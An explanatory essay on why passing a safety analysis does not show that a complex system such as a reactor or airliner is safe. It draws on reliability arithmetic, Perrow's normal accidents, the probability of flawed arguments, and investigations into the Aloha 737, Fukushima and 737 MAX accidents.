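# Why passing a safety analysis does not show that a complex system is safe, and what long operation adds

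## What a safety analysis claims, and what counts as a record of safe operation

In a safety analysis, engineers use a description of a system to argue that it is acceptably safe under stated assumptions. Makers of aircraft, reactors and railway signals carry out these analyses before a design enters service, and regulators rely on them when deciding whether to license it. The other main evidence is the service record, which comes later and shows how much the system has been used and what failures and near misses occurred during that use.

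People judge the reliability of ordinary products mainly by their record in use. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, gives the example of infantry rifles, whose reliability an army can calculate from how often they have failed. Nobody wants to learn how reliable a reactor or an airliner is by waiting for failures. Regulators need a reliability figure before the machine enters service, and usually before anyone builds it, so experts have to predict one.

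### A shutdown system with two channels

Most of the basic ideas can be explained with one small example, which Littlewood, Popov and Strigini use throughout *Assessing the reliability of diverse fault-tolerant software-based systems* (2002). The system's only job is to shut down an industrial plant when conditions inside become dangerous. It has two channels, A and B. Each reads its own sensors (A might measure pressure and B temperature) and runs its own program, and either can stop the plant alone. A demand is an occasion when the plant needs to be stopped, and the system fails on a demand only if neither channel stops the plant. The important measure is therefore the probability of failure on demand.

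*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a two-channel system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. One channel runs about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail no more than once in a thousand demands. The other is much simpler and needs no software to work.

Reliability and safety are different properties. Reliability is the probability that a system does what its specification requires, while safety is the absence of unacceptable harm. A channel that stops the plant every month for no reason is unreliable, but it leaves nobody exposed to the danger it guards against. If someone specifies the wrong temperature, a channel that always acts at exactly that temperature is reliable but dangerous. The US National Research Council's report *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) describes how the guidance software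 of the Ariane 4 rocket was dependable on that rocket, but engineers reused it on Ariane 5, where its assumptions about operating conditions no longer held, and the system failed catastrophically. The two properties are closer in aviation and nuclear regulation because, as Downer notes, regulators there express safety as a probability of catastrophic failure, which is why safety work involves so much reliability arithmetic.

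Wear and design faults also cause failures in different ways. A relay wears out at a random moment, so two relays of the same make seldom fail in the same hour, and a spare helps. A design fault is a mistake in the design, present in every copy, that causes a failure when the right conditions occur. If engineers made channel B by copying channel A, they would copy its design faults too, and both channels would fail on the same demand. This is why engineers give the two channels different programs. Code does not wear out, so software failures come from design faults. But Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reject the advice to "build it in hardware instead" because a hardware design of similar complexity may be just as hard to check for mistakes.

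### Four kinds of analysis

A failure-modes study works from the bottom up. The engineer lists the ways each part can fail, then traces each failure to its effect on the whole system. For channel A, the list might include a pressure sensor that sticks at its last reading, a relay that welds shut and a cable that breaks. The result is a table of failures and their consequences, including failures that nobody would notice when they happened. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for certifying airliners, says that an exhaustive part-by-part study is not feasible for modern microcircuits. Engineers then list lost or faulty functions instead, and can make up for the missing detail with pessimistic assumptions, for example that every failure mode leads to the outcome they fear.

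A fault tree works backward from an outcome, such as "the plant does not shut down on demand", to the events that could cause it. Here channel A *and* channel B must fail. Channel A fails if its sensor sticks *or* its program errs *or* its relay welds shut. The analyst continues down to events for which someone has failure data. Probabilities roughly add at an "or" if they are small, and multiply at an "and" if the events are independent. The tree also yields the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest sets of basic events sufficient to cause the outcome. "Sensor A sticks and relay B welds shut" is a cut set with two members. If both channels draw power from one supply and cannot act without it, the loss of that supply is a cut set with one member, and the second channel gives no protection against it.

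Probabilistic risk assessment covers the plant as a whole. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's introduction, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, describes a method that starts from initiating events, which are challenges to normal operation such as a break in a cooling pipe. Analysts estimate how often each event happens. They draw an event tree, which branches according to whether each system that should respond works or fails, and analyse each branching with a fault tree. If a pipe breaks once in a thousand years and the shutdown system fails on one demand in ten thousand, the path on which both happen has a frequency of once in ten million years. Adding the frequencies of all the paths that end in damage to the reactor core gives the core damage frequency. Two further levels of assessment estimate how often radioactivity escapes from the plant and how it affects people and land.

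Formal proof uses no failure data. It starts from a mathematical description of a program and a precise specification, for instance that the program requests a shutdown whenever the pressure reading exceeds the limit. A successful proof establishes this for every possible reading, while a test covers only the readings that someone tried. Littlewood and Strigini see two weaknesses. First, people and proof software make mistakes, which better technique can reduce. Second, a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, not to the product in the real world. A proof about channel A would still hold if a technician had connected the sensor to the wrong pipe.

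### What the conclusions depend on

All four conclusions are conditional. If the model of the system is right, the list of conditions is complete and the failure data are accurate, then the risk is below the stated figure. A proof has the same form, but it uses no failure data and concludes that the program has the stated property. A failure mode missing from the engineer's list is also missing from the table. An initiating event nobody thought of adds nothing to the core damage frequency, which is the same as giving it a frequency of zero. In such a case the figure will not describe the plant, even if the reasoning is faultless.

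Regulators and their advisers know this. The FAA requires applicants to identify and justify their assumptions, data and techniques, and it lists the independence of faults among the things that may be uncertain. The National Research Council wants every claim of dependability to state which properties it covers, to what level, and under what assumptions about the environment. It calls the argument that connects these to the evidence a dependability case. The more common term is safety case, which means a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Public statements tend to leave out the conditions. Downer quotes an FAA director who told the US Senate that an airline the agency calls safe is safe, and that "There is no gray area."

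### Multiplying the channels

Independence is the assumption that carries the most weight in a redundant design. Say that each channel of the shutdown system fails on one demand in ten thousand, a probability of 0.0001. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail on the same demand is

0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001,

or one in a hundred million. The second channel has improved the system ten-thousandfold on paper. The attraction for an assessor is plain, since engineers can test each channel to a modest standard and claim a very high one for the pair.

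The probability of a double failure equals the probability that A fails, multiplied by the probability that B fails *given that A has failed*. The second factor equals B's ordinary failure probability only if the two failures are independent. Suppose B fails in one of every hundred cases in which A fails. The probability of a double failure is then 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million, which is a hundred times higher than if the failures were independent, even though each channel is as reliable as before. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several supposedly independent parts fail for one shared reason, such as a fire, a maintenance error or a misconception in the specification that both design teams received.

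In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues treat it as well known that channels cannot be assumed to fail independently, partly because a demand that is hard for one design team is usually hard for the other. The FAA accordingly requires the applicant to prove independence. Its definitions count a set of failures as a single failure if they cannot be shown to be independent.

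Littlewood and Rushby give a product that avoids this objection. They suppose that channel B is so simple that it may be "perfect", meaning that it will never suffer a critical failure however long it runs. A formal proof is evidence of perfection but does not guarantee it. They show that the chance that A fails on a demand, multiplied by the chance that B is not perfect, gives a cautious upper limit on the chance that the system fails on a demand. With figures of 0.001 and 0.01, the limit would be one in 100,000. But the result assumes that the two figures are known. Assessors have only beliefs about them, and their doubts about one may be correlated with their doubts about the other.

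### A failure rate and confidence in it

A failure rate is the expected number of failures per hour, mile, flight or request. Littlewood and Rushby distinguish uncertainty in the world from uncertainty about the world, which includes doubt about the rate itself. In their example, the next toss of a coin is uncertain even to someone who knows that the coin is fair. Not knowing whether the coin is fair is uncertainty about the world, and many tosses would reduce it.

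In a statement such as "we have 95% confidence that the probability of failure on demand is below 0.001", the 0.001 describes the system and the 95% describes the evidence. In classical statistics, the 95% does so indirectly. It means that the test had a high chance of exposing the claim if the claim was wrong. Littlewood and colleagues show that this can lead to odd results. Suppose engineers test channel A alone on 100 demands and then the whole system on 50, with no failure in either test. The classical calculation gives less confidence in the whole system than in channel A, although a system that includes A and needs only one working channel cannot be less reliable than A. Bayesian methods avoid this problem. They start from a prior, which is the probability an assessor gives to a claim before counting the new evidence, and they produce a direct probability that the failure rate is below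 the limit, but the assessor has to state and defend the prior.

### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

The best-known numerical requirement in the field comes from Concorde. In the 1960s, by the FAA's account, British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They estimated that roughly a tenth of these came from the aircraft's systems, so they set the limit for all system failures together at one per ten million hours. Because adding up every hazard to check the total proved impractical, they assumed that an airliner has no more than a hundred failure conditions that could destroy it and gave each an equal share of the limit, one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982, and the figure has not changed since.

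Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, for one such system, the requirement means a chance of about 0.1 that a single catastrophic failure will occur in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The fleet would fly about 100 million hours in that time, or some nine hours a day for each aircraft. They find the requirement reasonable, given how many critical systems an aircraft carries. If all hundred of the assumed failure conditions were exactly at the limit, the same fleet could expect about ten catastrophic failures.

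The number applies only to combinations of failures, since the rules forbid any design in which a single failure, however improbable, leads to catastrophe. Littlewood and Strigini note that it also excludes software faults. For design errors in complex systems, the FAA relies instead on "development assurance", a disciplined process of specifying, checking and correcting that does not produce a failure rate. An applicant who meets the number has still not met the requirement if relevant experience, such as a service record, indicates that the failure can happen.

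### What a service record contains

A record of safe operation must first state exposure, the amount of use. The right unit depends on what the system does. The International Federation of Airworthiness observes that accident statistics may count flights, departures or flight hours. The choice can matter because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, flight-control failures are most dangerous at take-off and landing, which favours counting flights. For the shutdown system, the unit is the demand. If a plant ran for twenty years and needed an emergency shutdown five times, its shutdown system has had only five real trials.

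We can infer little from a system's exposure unless we also know its operating conditions, meaning the situations it meets in use and how often each occurs. A design fault causes failures only under certain conditions, so the same program can seem very reliable at one site and unreliable at another. According to Downer, humidity and changes in discipline in Vietnam undermined much of the US Army's earlier reliability data for its rifles.

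The record also includes failures and near misses. If operators of the shutdown system write down only whether the plant stopped, there are two possible entries, success and failure. If they log each channel, as Littlewood and colleagues recommend, there are four. In two of these, one channel failed to respond and the other shut down the plant, which the simpler log would show as a success. A period with no failure of the relevant kind is failure-free operation, which supports confidence in a low failure rate, though only slowly.

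Near misses matter most when accidents are rare. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, reports that equipment problems and near misses at American nuclear plants had led to core damage only once in four decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission feeds such events back into its risk assessments, calculates how much closer each one brought the plant to core damage, and grades its inspection findings from green to red. The grades depend on the same kind of model that analysts used before the plant opened.

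## Why a sound analysis can miss an unusual combination of conditions

Even the small shutdown system with two channels can fail if a sensor sticks in one channel while a relay welds shut in the other. A real plant has many more conditions that vary, such as whether a pump is running or under repair, whether the reactor is at full power or starting up, and whether an alarm is on or off. Most of these conditions are harmless alone, and many are not failures at all, but they can be dangerous when several coincide in a way that nobody considered.

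### More combinations than anyone can check

Thirty conditions, each either present or absent, form 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs, which a team could examine in a few weeks. They form 30 × 29 × 28 / 6 = 4,060 triples, which would take one person about a year at half an hour each. Setting every condition to present or absent gives 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824, full combinations. Checking one every second, day and night, would take 34 years. A 31st condition, perhaps a new safety device that is either working or not, adds 30 pairs and 435 triples and doubles the number of full combinations.

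Even if each combination is very rare, the total risk can be considerable. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, writes that a system with millions of interacting parts allows billions of unexpected interactions, so a few billion-to-one coincidences are almost inevitable. If a billion independent dangerous coincidences were possible at a plant, each with a one-in-a-billion chance in a given year, the chance of at least one that year would be about 63%. Nobody knows the true numbers for any plant, and most coincidences do no harm, but the example shows that analysts cannot dismiss all the combinations just because each one is improbable.

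Good methods, however, can cover many combinations of conditions without checking each one. A fault tree starts from the accident and traces back only the events that could lead to it. An engineer who tests a beam under a few loads can trust it under the loads in between, because a slightly heavier load bends the beam slightly more. But the first method works only if the tree correctly shows which conditions affect one another, and the second works only if the beam's behavior does not change suddenly between the tested loads.

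Software often does not behave smoothly. Littlewood and Strigini observe that digital systems fail because of specific, non-obvious combinations of events, while a mechanical part usually fails from too much of some identifiable stress. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the example of a widely used search routine that had been in Java's standard libraries for nine years before anyone discovered that it went wrong on very large lists.

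### What a proof leaves out

A formal proof about channel A's program holds for all billion combinations of 30 inputs at once, but it covers only the conditions in the description behind it. The people who wrote that description may have listed 30 conditions where the plant has 31. If the missing one is vibration from a nearby pump, which corrupts the pressure reading only during start-up, the plant does not shut down even though the proof is valid.

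Littlewood and Strigini consider this gap more fundamental than mistakes in the proof, and they find a similar weakness in reliability models built up from the parts of a system. Engineers often derive such a model from the design, so a model of how a program passes control between its modules typically leaves out jumps the designer did not plan and anything missing from the specification. Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no problem that qualified.

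### Parts that interact in ways nobody planned

After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that some systems will inevitably have accidents that nobody can foresee. He attributed this to two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines interactive complexity as the potential for parts to affect one another in unplanned ways that people cannot see or cannot immediately understand. It defines tight coupling as a condition in which a change in one part quickly changes many others.

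Downer illustrates the difference with a university and an assembly line. The university is complex but loosely coupled, since the collapse of its sociology department would not immediately disrupt the physics department. The assembly line is tightly coupled but simple, since one stoppage halts everything and the reason is easy to see. Perrow thought that nuclear plants and large aircraft were both complex and tightly coupled.

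In Downer's retelling of Perrow's account of Three Mile Island, moisture from a blocked water filter tripped valves that controlled the flow of cold water into the cooling system. The backup valves were closed too, but a tag hanging from a switch hid the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then stuck in the wrong position while its indicator light showed it in the correct position. Valves stick in every plant, and none of these faults was remarkable, so nothing distinguished them beforehand as signs of an accident. The same combination would probably never happen again, so correcting those particular faults would do little to prevent other combinations.

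The interacting parts may look unimportant. In *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, Collins describes a case from Perrow's book in which trouble with an airliner's coffee maker eventually left the crew unable to use the landing flaps or reverse thrust. The antiskid system was not working either. The brakes caught fire under heavy use and failed, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

Perrow's examples begin with something breaking, but an accident can also happen when every component works. *Software System Safety* (Leveson, 2004) illustrates this with a computer-controlled chemical reactor. Suppose the computer follows a seemingly prudent instruction to hold every valve in its current position when any alarm sounds, so that the operators can investigate. If an unrelated alarm sounds just after the computer has let in the catalyst, and before it has opened the cooling water, the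 reactor overheats even though the alarm, the valves and the program all did what their specifications required.

A failure-modes study has no row for this accident, because each row describes a failure. According to the *STPA Primer*, a guide to a newer method of hazard analysis, engineers designed the traditional methods to prevent accidents in which components fail. The newer method also covers design flaws and unsafe interactions between parts. Analysts who use it find more causes of accidents, but they still work from a description of the system.

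### Whether such accidents are inevitable

Perrow doubted that more safeguards would help, since they add parts that can interact. Dulac and colleagues describe a near meltdown at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966. A piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off inside the reactor and stopped the flow of coolant to the core.

Another group of researchers reached a more hopeful view by studying what they call high-reliability organisations. According to Dulac and colleagues, who criticise this school, these researchers studied two aircraft carriers, US air traffic control, electricity grid management and firefighting teams, and found hazardous operations with very few accidents. They attributed this to leaders who prioritised both safety and performance, a culture of reliability throughout the organisation, learning from accidents and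 near misses, and extensive redundancy.

However, these organisations may not be the kind that Perrow had in mind. Dulac and colleagues point out that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling. They divided the airspace into sectors, limited the handovers between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can usually delay or divert a landing. The researchers themselves wrote that people in such organisations know "almost everything technical about what they are doing". By contrast, the Space Shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, though some had backups, and over 3,000 waivers allowed it to fly with possible problems unresolved.

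Dulac and colleagues nevertheless think Perrow was too pessimistic, because he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy. Designers can also remove a hazardous material, simplify the design or loosen the coupling, which leaves fewer interactions to worry about. They can limit the harm from causes they have not identified too, for example by putting lifeboats on a ship without first listing every way it could sink.

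This is a better reply to Perrow than the record of the aircraft carriers, though it helps least where a system has to be complex to do its job. Perrow's theory is also incomplete, because it identifies the systems to worry about but doesn't give a failure rate for any of them. By "normal" he meant inevitable, not common, and Downer notes that he did not count the Challenger, Bhopal or Chernobyl disasters as normal accidents. An accident can be inevitable in the long run and still be very unlikely during the forty years that a plant operates.

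### How anyone could know that a model is complete

Downer's objection also applies to simple systems. To rely on a test or a model, engineers must judge that it resembles the real world in every respect that matters. The number of such judgements may be infinite, and engineers have no rigorous way to check that they have considered them all. Philosophers call this the problem of relevance.

A twin-engine airliner can stay in the air on one engine. But birds fly in flocks, so if a bird hits one engine, another bird is more likely to hit the other. The chance of losing both engines is therefore higher than the product of their separate failure probabilities. An engineer who has thought of flocks can include them in the model, but the model will still leave out any shared cause that nobody has thought of yet.

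Some of the missing facts are unknown to the whole profession. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer uses the term "epistemic accident" for a failure caused by a well-founded but wrong engineering belief. His example is a 1988 accident in which a Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage in flight. Engineers had believed that cracks too small to notice could not grow to a dangerous length between inspections. They had not realised that a row of tiny cracks between rivets could suddenly join up.

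Downer agrees with the historian Edward Constant that "most of our stuff works most of the time", but he argues that whether a model is good enough depends on how much reliability is required. A model that is wrong in one case in a thousand may be excellent for designing telephones, but it cannot support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. Regulators have usually predicted the reliability of airliners correctly, even though this argument seems to make it unknowable in advance. Downer attributes their success to the service record of earlier, very similar designs.

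The problem of relevance shows that nobody can be certain a model is complete. It does not show that a particular model has left out anything important, or how likely that is. To estimate that likelihood, an assessor has to assign a probability to the analysis being sound.

### Putting a probability on a flawed argument

Ord and colleagues ask what a reader should believe after a report concludes that the probability of some catastrophe is one in a billion. The report has given the probability of the catastrophe *if its argument is sound*. Let X be the event that the catastrophe happens and A the claim that the argument is sound. Since the argument is either sound or not,

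P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not-A).

Multiplying out each term, as for a double failure of the two channels, gives

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A).

The report gives only P(X given A), the probability of a catastrophe if its argument is sound. In Ord and colleagues' example, this is one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so the reader puts the chance that it is flawed at one in a thousand. The reader also thinks a catastrophe is unlikely even if the argument is flawed, and puts that chance at one in a thousand too. The probability of both a flaw and a catastrophe is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total probability of a catastrophe is therefore just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the analysts refined their work and reached one in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

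Doubt about an argument raises an extremely low risk estimate, because almost any value for the risk if the argument is flawed will be higher. Ord and colleagues accept that for ordinary risks, doubt could lower the estimate as well as raise it. For a risk of 10%, the adjustment would be trivial. Even a claim that the catastrophe is impossible gives a probability of zero only if the argument is sound.

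An argument can be unsound because of its theory, its model or its calculations. Ord and colleagues give the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 as an example of an error caused by a bad model. The designers understood the physics but left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because of flawed theory, since nobody at the time knew about radioactive heating.

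To estimate how often arguments fail, they collect error rates from other fields:

- Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.
- In hospitals, roughly 1 to 2% of drug administrations involved a dose error.
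- About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.
- Audits of spreadsheets in real use found error rates of around 88%.

None of these figures is an error rate for safety analyses. Many of the errors would not change a conclusion, and a safety analysis usually gets more checking than a spreadsheet. But many seriously flawed papers are never retracted, and a long analysis has many places where a mistake can occur. Given these figures, one in a thousand is a reasonable guess for the chance of a serious flaw, and one in a billion is very hard to believe.

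### The particle colliders

Ord and colleagues apply the formula to fears that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. Some people worried that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven would produce hypothetical "strange matter" able to convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have long caused similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the Moon or the stars. An influential analysis based on this argument put the risk below two in a billion per year.

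The analysis needed about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. The risk of disaster from such an error would then exceed the published figure unless the chance of disaster, given an error, was below about one in 1.5 million.

After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the safety argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody can live on a planet that has not survived. Experts had relied on the flawed argument for years. Its conclusion still held after Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the flaw, and they put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

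Concern about the Large Hadron Collider, at CERN near Geneva, centred on black holes. Ord and colleagues assume, for illustration, that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it. Since the destruction of the Earth would kill 6.5 billion people, the probability of disaster must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They knew of no substantive argument for such a low value. They did not claim that the collider was dangerous, but concluded that the existing safety report should not be treated as conclusive.

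According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists had published no odds for a black-hole disaster, but at a conference Michelangelo Mangano, an author of the main risk analysis, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if a safety argument had only a one-in-a-million chance of being flawed, the overall risk could be that low only if the chance of disaster given a flaw were below 10⁻³⁴. It is hard to see what evidence could support such a number.

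### A newly certified airliner

Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, applies the same reasoning to a newly certified airliner. Suppose that 90% of new models have an accident probability of at most one in 10 million per flight, as claimed, while the other 10% prove much worse, at one in 100. Passengers who know nothing more about a new model accept a risk of up to

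0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00100009,

or about one in 1,000. This is ten thousand times the claimed risk, and almost all of it comes from the second term. The table shows what happens when one of the inputs changes.

| Claimed risk per flight | Confidence in the claim | Risk if the claim is wrong | Upper limit on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 90% | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 1,000 |
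| 1 in 1 billion | 90% | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 99% | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 90% | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |

Becoming surer of the claim, or limiting the possible harm if it is wrong, helps much more here than making the claim a hundred times stronger, which achieves nothing.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini give the general version of this calculation in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*. Their formula differs slightly from that of Ord and colleagues, who consider whether the argument is sound. Bishop and colleagues consider whether the claimed limit is true, which it can be even if the argument is unsound. They also use the worst risk that the assessor finds believable if the claim is false, so the result is an upper limit, not a forecast. Strigini's percentages are illustrative and don't come from a count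 of aircraft. He adds that the limit falls as a new aircraft model flies without surprises under close monitoring.

### Margins, second arguments and guesswork

Engineers have long used safety margins to deal with conditions they did not list. For example, they make a lift cable several times stronger than the calculated load requires. Rust, cold and a badly fitted pulley may all be missing from the calculation, but each either weakens the cable or increases the load on it, so the same margin can cover them all. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this works where there is an identifiable stress and the system responds to it continuously. A program has no equivalent margin. Giving it twice the memory it needs does not protect it from a wrong instruction that it reaches only during start-up.

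Margins can fail in metal too if the engineers have misunderstood how it breaks. The designers of the 737 had allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long. According to Downer, small cracks joined up in 1988 to form a longer one, and the straps meant to contain a tear did not stop it.

A second, independent argument also reduces the doubt. If each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Ord and colleagues praise the main black-hole analysis for using several arguments. The first is that black holes would quickly decay, and the second is that even if they did not, they would be unable to shed their electric charge. If both were wrong, the survival of very dense stars would still show that any black holes must grow too slowly to matter. But two arguments, like two channels, can share a mistake, for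 instance if the same people wrote both or both rely on the same theory.

Strigini recommends "backup claims" for a similar reason. An assessor might say that even if the claim of one in 10 million is wrong, other facts about the aircraft support one in 10,000. This would be superfluous if the main claim were certain, but regulators like to see it, and Strigini thinks they are right. If the assessor is certain of the backup claim, the limit in his example falls to about one in 100,000, as in the last row of the table. If the assessor is only 90% confident in the backup, and still assumes one in 100 if both claims are wrong, the limit is about one in 9,000.

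The most serious weakness of this approach is that it relies on a guess about how large the risk is if the argument is flawed. In the one-in-a-billion example, changing that guess from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the total risk from one in a million to about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what the value should be for the Large Hadron Collider.

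They also consider the objection that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since no argument for its safety is certain either. They answer that a disaster seems just as likely to follow from *not* dropping it, so the two doubts cancel. They allow that their own argument might be flawed too. If there were a 90% chance that readers should take the report's one in a billion at face value, and a 10% chance that one in a million was right, the combined figure would be about one in 10 million, still a hundred times the report's.

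So the formula cannot give a trustworthy risk figure without evidence about flawed analyses, but it shows which evidence is missing. Bishop and colleagues suggest that companies and regulators study how often safety claims have turned out to be wrong, and how badly. Their impression is that the errors are usually not very dangerous.

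## What accident investigations found in systems that had passed their analyses

Official accident investigations are the fullest public record of safety claims that turned out to be wrong. Investigators can examine the wreckage, read internal documents and question the people who approved the design, so they often identify which assumption was wrong. The four cases below involve aircraft, a power station and an electricity grid that had met, or appeared to have met, the safety rules that applied to them.

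### An old fuselage in Hawaii

On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 with 95 people on board lost about 18 feet of its upper fuselage at 24,000 feet. The rush of air carried a flight attendant out of the cabin. She was the only person to die, and the pilots landed on Maui.

Boeing had designed the fuselage to survive a torn skin. Straps divided the skin into panels about ten inches square. A crack that reached a strap was supposed to change direction, so the skin would flap open and release the pressure safely. Downer describes two tests. In one, engineers expected the worst hole to come from a broken engine blade, so they drove a pair of 15-inch blades into a pressurised section, and the skin flapped open as intended. In the other, they pressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of flights in its planned life, and found no major cracks.

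The Aloha aircraft had made 89,680 flights, more than its planned life but far fewer than the test had simulated. But the test fuselage was new, dry and properly glued. The FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, a review of lessons from the accident, explains that on early 737s the glue between overlapping panels was meant to carry the load from cabin pressure, but was hard to apply well in the factory. Where it failed, moisture got in, corroded the metal and forced the panels further apart. The load then passed to the rivets, and cracks started at the sharp edges of their holes. Hawaii's salt air made the corrosion worse, and the airline's short flights, about 24 minutes on average, put the fuselage through many pressure cycles. Eventually the small cracks along one row of rivets joined up.

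The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1989), a letter to the FAA, confirms that certification did not require Boeing to consider cracks at many rivets at once. The Board thought good glue on the test piece was probably why the long pressure test had produced no cracks.

Because Boeing trusted the straps to make a torn skin flap open and be obvious, it also left the skin out of a special inspection programme for older aircraft. The FAA notes that several tests and the fleet's own history had seemed to confirm this reasoning. The belief was mistaken, and it weakened both the protection from the straps and the search for cracks.

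The airline's maintenance plan had a similar weakness. Fuselage fatigue depends mainly on the number of flights, but Aloha scheduled its major checks by flight hours. Its interval of 15,000 hours was shorter than the 20,000 Boeing recommended, yet its aircraft made one and a half times as many flights between checks as they should have.

The joints had shown signs of trouble for 18 years. Airlines reported corrosion in them in 1970, and Boeing changed the design in 1972. In 1974 Boeing advised airlines to look for fatigue cracks there, before anyone had found one in service. Aloha itself reported the first such crack in 1984. In 1987 Boeing issued an alert about all the joints of this type, but the FAA made inspections compulsory only for the joints where it thought cracks most likely. The joint that failed was not among them, although Aloha had previously found a 7.5-inch crack in the same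 joint on another of its 737s.

Even the mandatory inspection missed cracks that the required equipment could have detected. In a second *Safety Recommendation* (1989), to the airlines' trade association, the NTSB wrote that inspectors had to look closely at about 1,300 rivets from scaffolding or the top of the fuselage, and that Aloha did most of its maintenance at night. On the day of the accident, a passenger noticed a crack as she boarded but did not tell the crew.

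### One flood at Fukushima

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The operating reactors shut down and the emergency diesel generators started, as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the site. Only one of the plant's 13 generators could still supply power, and it served the two newest reactors. Without adequate cooling, the fuel in three of the other reactors melted.

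The plant's owner, TEPCO, had planned for a tsunami of about 6 metres, and the wave was more than twice as high. The safety analysis also assumed that the backup generators would fail independently, so that one could replace another. But most of them stood in basements, where a flood that stopped one would almost certainly stop the one next to it. A few air-cooled generators were on higher ground or higher floors. Some of these stayed dry but were useless, because the water had flooded the electrical switchgear that connected them to the reactors.

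The International Atomic Energy Agency (2015) found in *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* that the plant's probabilistic risk assessments had not considered flooding, so the calculated risk did not include it. Under Japanese design guidance, operators also did not have to plan for a long loss of all alternating-current power, because repairs to the power lines or generators could be expected.

An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported in 2012 that the Fukushima Daiichi accident could and should have been foreseen. It found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. In 2008, TEPCO's own engineers calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible. Managers treated the figure as hypothetical, asked for more study, and had not moved the backup generators when the tsunami struck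 in 2011.

### Two crashes of the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, the sensor in use gave a false reading and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. The two crashes killed 346 people.

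Boeing's engineers had considered that MCAS might act when it should not. They assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem, correct it with the normal controls and, if necessary, switch off the motor that moved the tail. They therefore classed the failure as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". This made a single sensor acceptable, because the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe applies only to failures that engineers have classed as catastrophic. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 report on the Lion Air crash that the use of one sensor had met the certification requirements, and that the assumptions about pilots followed industry guidance but were wrong.

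In a 2019 report on the certification, the NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests of pilots' reactions had reproduced the movement of the tail but not the sensor fault behind it. In a real flight, that fault also made the control column shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. The pilots had to work out which of several alarms mattered while MCAS kept moving the tail.

The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator in 2012 and had described the result as catastrophic. A more obvious warning came the night before the Lion Air crash, when another crew faced the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely after switching off the tail motor.

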